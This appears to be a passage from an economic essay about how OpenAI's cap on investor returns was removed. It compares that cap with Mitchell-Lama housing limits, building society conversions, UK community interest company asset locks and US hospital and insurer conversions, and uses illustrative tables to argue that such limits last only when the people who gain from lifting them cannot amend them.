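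Microsoft invested that July under separate terms and was not part of the 100-times round, according to Fortune (2019). In an email that GeekWire found among the court documents in the Musk case, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that OpenAI's cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure, its cloud computing business. The cap applied only to Microsoft's returns as an investor, so it did not limit what the company could earn as a supplier.

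### Why a cap is tested late

Suppose an investor buys 10% of a laboratory for $100 million, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, or $10 billion. This example ignores dilution, the shrinking of an early investor's percentage as a company issues new shares. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Value of the company | 10% stake without a cap | 10% stake with the cap | Gain from removing the cap |
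|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 500 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 852 | 85.2 | 10 | 75.2 |
| 1,250 | 125 | 10 | 115 |

OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in May 2026. In November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put it at $1.25 trillion. That figure was still a target on December 1, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), which reports that the company had wanted at least $1.4 trillion but found too little interest.

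The cap costs the investor nothing until the company is worth more than $100 billion. After that, the gain from removing it grows faster than the company's value. When the value doubles from $200 billion to $400 billion, the gain triples from $10 billion to $30 billion. The theory predicts that a promise will fail in this situation, because the gain from breaking it, T, outgrows whatever the investor would lose. The fact that everyone respected the cap in earlier years is little evidence of its strength, because it had not yet cost the investor any money.

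Investors who expect growth will object to the cap before it limits their returns. When the company is worth $50 billion, a one-in-ten chance of it reaching $852 billion would already make removing the cap worth about $7.5 billion to the investor on average.

A high cap also leaves investors' incentives unchanged until they reach it. Until the company is worth $100 billion, this investor gains as much from each extra dollar of profit as any ordinary shareholder, and has the same reason to want safety tests skipped.

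### How the cap changed

OpenAI gave later investors lower caps. By 2021 new investments were capped at single-digit multiples, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that corrects the common belief that every investor had a cap of 100 times. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 show a target return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, or about seven times the money invested.

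But Microsoft's limit was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation adjustments, until Microsoft had received the full amount, according to Luciano-Adams (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Even without the inflation adjustments, $92 billion would become about $190 billion after four years and $570 billion after ten. Investors can reasonably ask for a larger return if they wait longer for it. But if the company's value grew by less than 20% a year, the cap would become looser every year.

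The press reported the 20% rise in 2023, but according to the forum post, OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged it. The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) recalls that in May 2023 Altman told Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped profits for investors and employees. The caps were binding, but members of the public who were reassured by them would have wanted to know that the caps were about to start growing.

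By 2025 investors had more leverage. OpenAI said in a court filing that investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on the right to escape some commitments, or get their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. In a letter to staff that May, published in OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one laboratory looked likely to dominate, "but doesn't in a world of many great AGI companies". The restructuring that October replaced capped interests with ordinary stock.

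Microsoft also had to agree. Under the 2019 partnership terms, major decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. Microsoft, which had the most to gain from removing the cap, could therefore veto any restructuring that kept it. The nonprofit's board could also refuse, but only the two attorneys general represented the public, which the cap was meant to benefit.

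### What the nonprofit received for it

The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received 26% of the company's ordinary stock. Whether this was a fair trade depends on what the company was worth. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 terms OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion before any money above the caps reached the nonprofit. About $6 billion of that was the nonprofit's own share.

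The next table compares the two claims, in billions of dollars, if OpenAI had paid out its whole value at once. The figures are rough because they leave out the annual 20% rises and the claims of investors who arrived after 2023, both of which would have reduced the nonprofit's share under the old terms.

| Value paid out | Nonprofit under the 2023 terms | Nonprofit with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
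| 275 | 6 | 72 |
| 353 | 84 | 92 |
| 500 | 231 | 130 |
| 1,250 | 981 | 325 |

Goldman Sachs, which advised OpenAI, valued the company at $353 billion during the negotiations. At that value, the nonprofit did slightly better with stock than under the old terms. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, suggested $122 billion to $177 billion, which would have left the nonprofit with almost nothing under the old terms. But investors were paying a price that implied $500 billion, and at that value the nonprofit gave up about $100 billion. The table also understates the value of the old claim, because a right to everything above a threshold is especially valuable when a company might become enormous, as OpenAI had always said it might.

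Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion. The higher figure depends on confidence in OpenAI's later growth, which no longer looks unreasonable given the target of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI responds that the nonprofit's directors were guided by independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously.

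Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received most of its money last, after the investors. It can use ordinary stock much earlier. Not for Private Gain (2026) opposes the restructuring but counts this as a benefit.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would take growth of almost 17% a year. OpenAI's *Our structure* calls the extra equity "significant" but gives no formula. The warrant preserves part of the original idea, because it would shift some wealth from investors to the nonprofit if the company became extraordinarily valuable. Like the cap, it will cost the other shareholders nothing for years and could then become very expensive, so they may eventually want to renegotiate it.

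### Landlords who were allowed to leave

New York's Mitchell-Lama program, created in 1955, offered developers cheap mortgages and tax relief to build apartments for middle-income tenants. In return, owners accepted regulated rents and a cap on dividends, initially 6% of their investment a year. The state counts 269 developments with more than 105,000 apartments. Most owners could leave after 20 years if they paid off the mortgage.

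Few left while the city's property market was weak. More left in the late 1990s and 2000s, as the gap between market and regulated rents widened. In 2007 the owners of Starrett City, a Brooklyn complex with almost 5,900 apartments, agreed to sell it for $1.3 billion. Critics doubted that the buyer could recover the price without raising rents, and federal and state officials refused to approve the sale.

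Residents can face the same temptation as landlords. Many Mitchell-Lama buildings are cooperatives whose residents must resell their shares at a low price when they move out. In 2014 the residents of Southbridge Towers in Lower Manhattan voted to leave the program, which let them sell at market prices. They barely reached the required two-thirds majority. New York has since raised the threshold to 80%.

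The federal government made similar bargains in the 1960s and 1970s. It subsidized 40-year mortgages for landlords who agreed to take annual profits of no more than 6% of their initial equity. Many could end the restrictions by repaying their mortgages after 20 years. As those dates approached, Congress limited early repayment in 1987 and 1990, then restored the right in 1996. Owners sued for compensation because the government had taken away an exit it had promised them. Making a limit permanent at the start is much easier than extending it once people have planned around its end.

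*Multifamily Properties: Opting In, Opting Out and Remaining Affordable*, a study published by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in 2006, examined which subsidized landlords left their subsidy programs between 1998 and 2004. For-profit owners were more likely to leave than nonprofit ones, and owners were more likely to leave where their subsidized rents were low compared with local market rents. This pattern fits the theory that people leave when leaving is more profitable, but the study was observational, so other differences between owners could explain part of it.

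The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that landlords renewed 92% of expiring rent-subsidy contracts between 2001 and 2005. Many had little to gain from leaving because the subsidized rent was close to or above the market rent. From 1999 the government also raised some subsidized rents to market levels to persuade landlords to stay. It could do this because it was paying the subsidy, but nobody is in a position to pay the investors in a trillion-dollar AI company to keep a cap on their returns.

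### Building societies and their windfalls

Building societies are British mortgage lenders that belong to their savers and borrowers. Over generations they built up reserves that no member could withdraw. A 1986 law let members vote to turn their society into a company and receive shares in it, which gave current members wealth that earlier members had helped build.

The building society Abbey National became a shareholder-owned company in 1989. The Halifax, founded in 1853, followed in 1997 and gave about 7.5 million members free shares worth more than £2,000 per member on average. People with no attachment to mutual ownership, known as carpetbaggers, opened accounts at the remaining societies, hoping to vote for conversion and receive another windfall.

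In November 1997 Nationwide, the largest remaining society, began requiring new members to assign any windfall to charity. Other societies did the same, often for a member's first five years. The rule removed the reason to join just for the money, but it still allowed conversion and took nothing from existing members. Nationwide's members narrowly rejected conversion in 1998. Bradford & Bingley's members voted to convert in 1999, against their board's advice, and in 2000 it became the last society to do so.

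The charity rule was probably only one reason the wave ended. Societies had also campaigned hard for mutual ownership, and those whose members most wanted to convert had already done so. The rule's main limitation was that it came too late to affect millions of existing members, as the close vote at Nationwide shows.

An AI company could apply the idea to investors and staff who join during a boom by issuing their shares on the condition that any gain from lifting a payout limit goes to charity. These shareholders could still vote to lift the limit if they thought it was harming the company, but they would not profit from doing so.

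Customers seem to have paid for some of the windfalls. The economist Shelagh Heffernan compared the interest rates of converted and mutual lenders and found that conversion tended to benefit shareholders at customers' expense. None of the converted building societies survives as an independent company. The state took over Northern Rock and parts of Bradford & Bingley in 2008, and larger banks bought the others.

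### The asset lock

British law has offered a more permanent limit since 2005. A community interest company must serve a community purpose, and an asset lock restricts what it can do with its assets. It may use them for its purpose or sell them at full market value. It may give them away or sell them for less only to benefit the community or to pass them to another body with an asset lock, such as a charity. If the company closes, it pays its debts, its owners can get back what they paid for their shares, and the rest goes to another asset-locked body.

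The members of a community interest company (CIC) cannot vote to remove its asset lock. A CIC can close or become a charity, but it can't turn itself into an ordinary company. Members therefore have no windfall to campaign for, however valuable the company becomes. A public regulator can also investigate and replace directors.

CICs that have shareholders can pay them dividends, but investors outside the charitable sector can receive no more than 35% of the profits available for distribution. The government originally limited the dividend on each share as well. It relaxed that limit in 2010 and abolished it in 2014, after complaints that it was complicated and put investors off. It kept the asset lock throughout.

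The government loosened its limit in a better way than OpenAI did. It consulted the public, announced the change, and had nothing to gain from the extra dividends. It also kept the asset lock, the rule that mattered most to the communities concerned. But it faced little pressure. Most CICs are small and most have no shareholders, so the asset lock has never been tested with large sums of money at stake.

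### What happens after conversion

Lifting a payout limit matters only to those who would otherwise have received the money, unless it also changes how the organization behaves. The best evidence on whether it does comes from American hospitals and health insurers, many of which have changed from nonprofit to for-profit ownership.

Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan followed Medicare patients at hospitals before and after a change of ownership. In the first one to two years after a hospital became for-profit, its profits rose sharply, it employed fewer staff, and more of its patients died. After that, the effect on quality was much smaller. Hospitals that stopped being for-profit showed no similar decline. The researchers had predicted that owners would cut quality where patients can't easily see it, and death rates are hard for outsiders to judge because hospitals treat different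 mixes of patients.

A larger, later study is more reassuring. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converting hospitals' finances improved more, but the researchers found no difference in death rates or in the share of patients who were poor or from minorities. However, an earlier study by Kenneth Thorpe and two colleagues found that hospitals provided less unpaid care after converting.

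The studies cover different decades, and regulators had become stricter about the terms of conversions by the 2000s. Many nonprofit hospitals behave much like for-profit ones, so a change of legal form may change little else. Hospitals also choose to convert, often because they are short of money, and those hospitals might have cut staff under any owner.

For insurers, the effect of becoming for-profit depended on competition. Leemore Dafny used data on what employers paid for coverage to study Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans that converted in 11 states. Where the converting plan had a large market share, premiums rose by about 13%, and its rivals raised their prices too. She found no such increase where the plan had a small share. In the markets where premiums rose, more people enrolled in Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, which suggests that some had lost affordable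 private coverage. An earlier comparison of states by Christopher Conover and two colleagues found that conversions had little effect on health spending or the number of uninsured people.

Together these studies suggest that owners use their new freedom to pursue profit where customers can't go elsewhere or can't see the difference, as with an AI company's safety tests. Removing OpenAI's cap was a smaller change than a hospital's conversion, because OpenAI was already selling products for profit before 2025 and its nonprofit kept control afterward. The change is also too recent for anyone to have measured its effects.

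When a nonprofit converts to a for-profit, the amount charity receives also depends on who bargains for it. Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993 and at first offered little to charity in return. After regulators and consumer groups objected, it endowed two foundations with more than $3 billion in 1996. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected WellPoint's proposed $1.37 billion purchase of CareFirst, another Blue Cross insurer, partly because CareFirst's board had not secured a fair price. In both cases, the companies knew that regulators had the power to refuse.

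### Do caps starve companies of capital?

OpenAI's main argument against its cap was that it needed "hundreds of billions of dollars" for computing and might eventually need trillions. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could not offer ordinary stock to investors and staff.

Even a very high cap can matter to investors. Suppose an investment has a 90% chance of losing everything, a 9% chance of returning 10 times the stake, and a 1% chance of returning 500 times. Without a cap, the average return is 5.9 times the stake. With a cap of 100 times, it is 1.9 times. The capped investment is still attractive on its own, but a similar company without a cap is a much better one. Altman's point about a world with many AI companies is therefore sound, because a cap is easiest to sustain when investors have no alternative.

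OpenAI raised $13 billion from Microsoft while its cap on investor returns was in place. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the return could as easily have been zero, and a limit of seven times the stake did not deter him. The cap seems to have become a serious obstacle only when OpenAI needed far larger sums from investors who were buying in at a high price.

Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have refused a cap but sees no reason to lift it for old ones. Microsoft had already invested, so OpenAI didn't need to remove its cap to attract that money. OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and left the earlier caps in place. This is the strongest point against the way OpenAI removed the cap, though Microsoft could have used its veto to block such a plan. Early staff might also have resented newcomers getting better terms. The need for capital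 explains why OpenAI wanted to change its terms for new investments, but Microsoft's bargaining position better explains why the change also covered existing ones.

A limit on paying out profit may burden small organizations more, as the complaints about the CIC dividend rules suggest. A strict limit, like Patagonia's ownership structure, suits a business that needs little outside money.

### Permanence, recipients and the power to amend

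The limits differ in how long they last, who receives the excess, and who can change them.

| Limit | Intended to last | Who receives the excess | Who could lift it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap | Indefinitely | The nonprofit | The nonprofit's board and investors | Removed after six years |
| Mitchell-Lama rentals | Usually 20 years | Tenants, through lower rents | The owner, after that date | Many left when rents rose |
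| Building society reserves | Indefinitely | Future members | Current members, after 1986 | Most large societies converted |
| CIC asset lock | Permanently | The community | Parliament | Still in place, but at low stakes |

Although OpenAI's cap and the building societies' reserves had no end date, both disappeared once the people who could change them stood to gain. A fixed end date is worse in one way, because everyone can plan for it, but the Mitchell-Lama program at least secured 20 years of lower rents. OpenAI's investors gave up nothing in the six years their cap existed, unless they accepted worse terms because of it.

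Whether a limit lasted depended mostly on who had the power to amend it. The limit that has survived intact is the one that owners can't remove by themselves. The comparison isn't a fair test, since no CIC has been worth nearly as much as OpenAI or the Halifax, but the cases within each group support the same conclusion. Officials who stood to gain nothing from the sales of Starrett City and CareFirst blocked them, while residents and savers who stood to gain from lifting a limit often voted to lift it.

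The recipient matters mainly because it determines who will defend the limit. Future members of a building society could not vote, and the public could not bargain with Microsoft. OpenAI's nonprofit should have been a good defender because it was a single, well-advised recipient with the legal power to refuse. But its directors also wanted the company to keep raising money, which gave them a reason to give up part of the nonprofit's claim.

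A cap on investors' returns from an AI company would be more credible if a separate body received the excess, had its own advisers, and had to consent to any change. That body's directors should have no role in running the company or raising its money. A lower cap would also help, because investors would reach it while the sums were still modest, showing early whether they meant to honor it. But a low cap deters investors when a young laboratory has the least to offer them, and founders who need their money will be tempted to set the cap so high that nobody expects to reach it.
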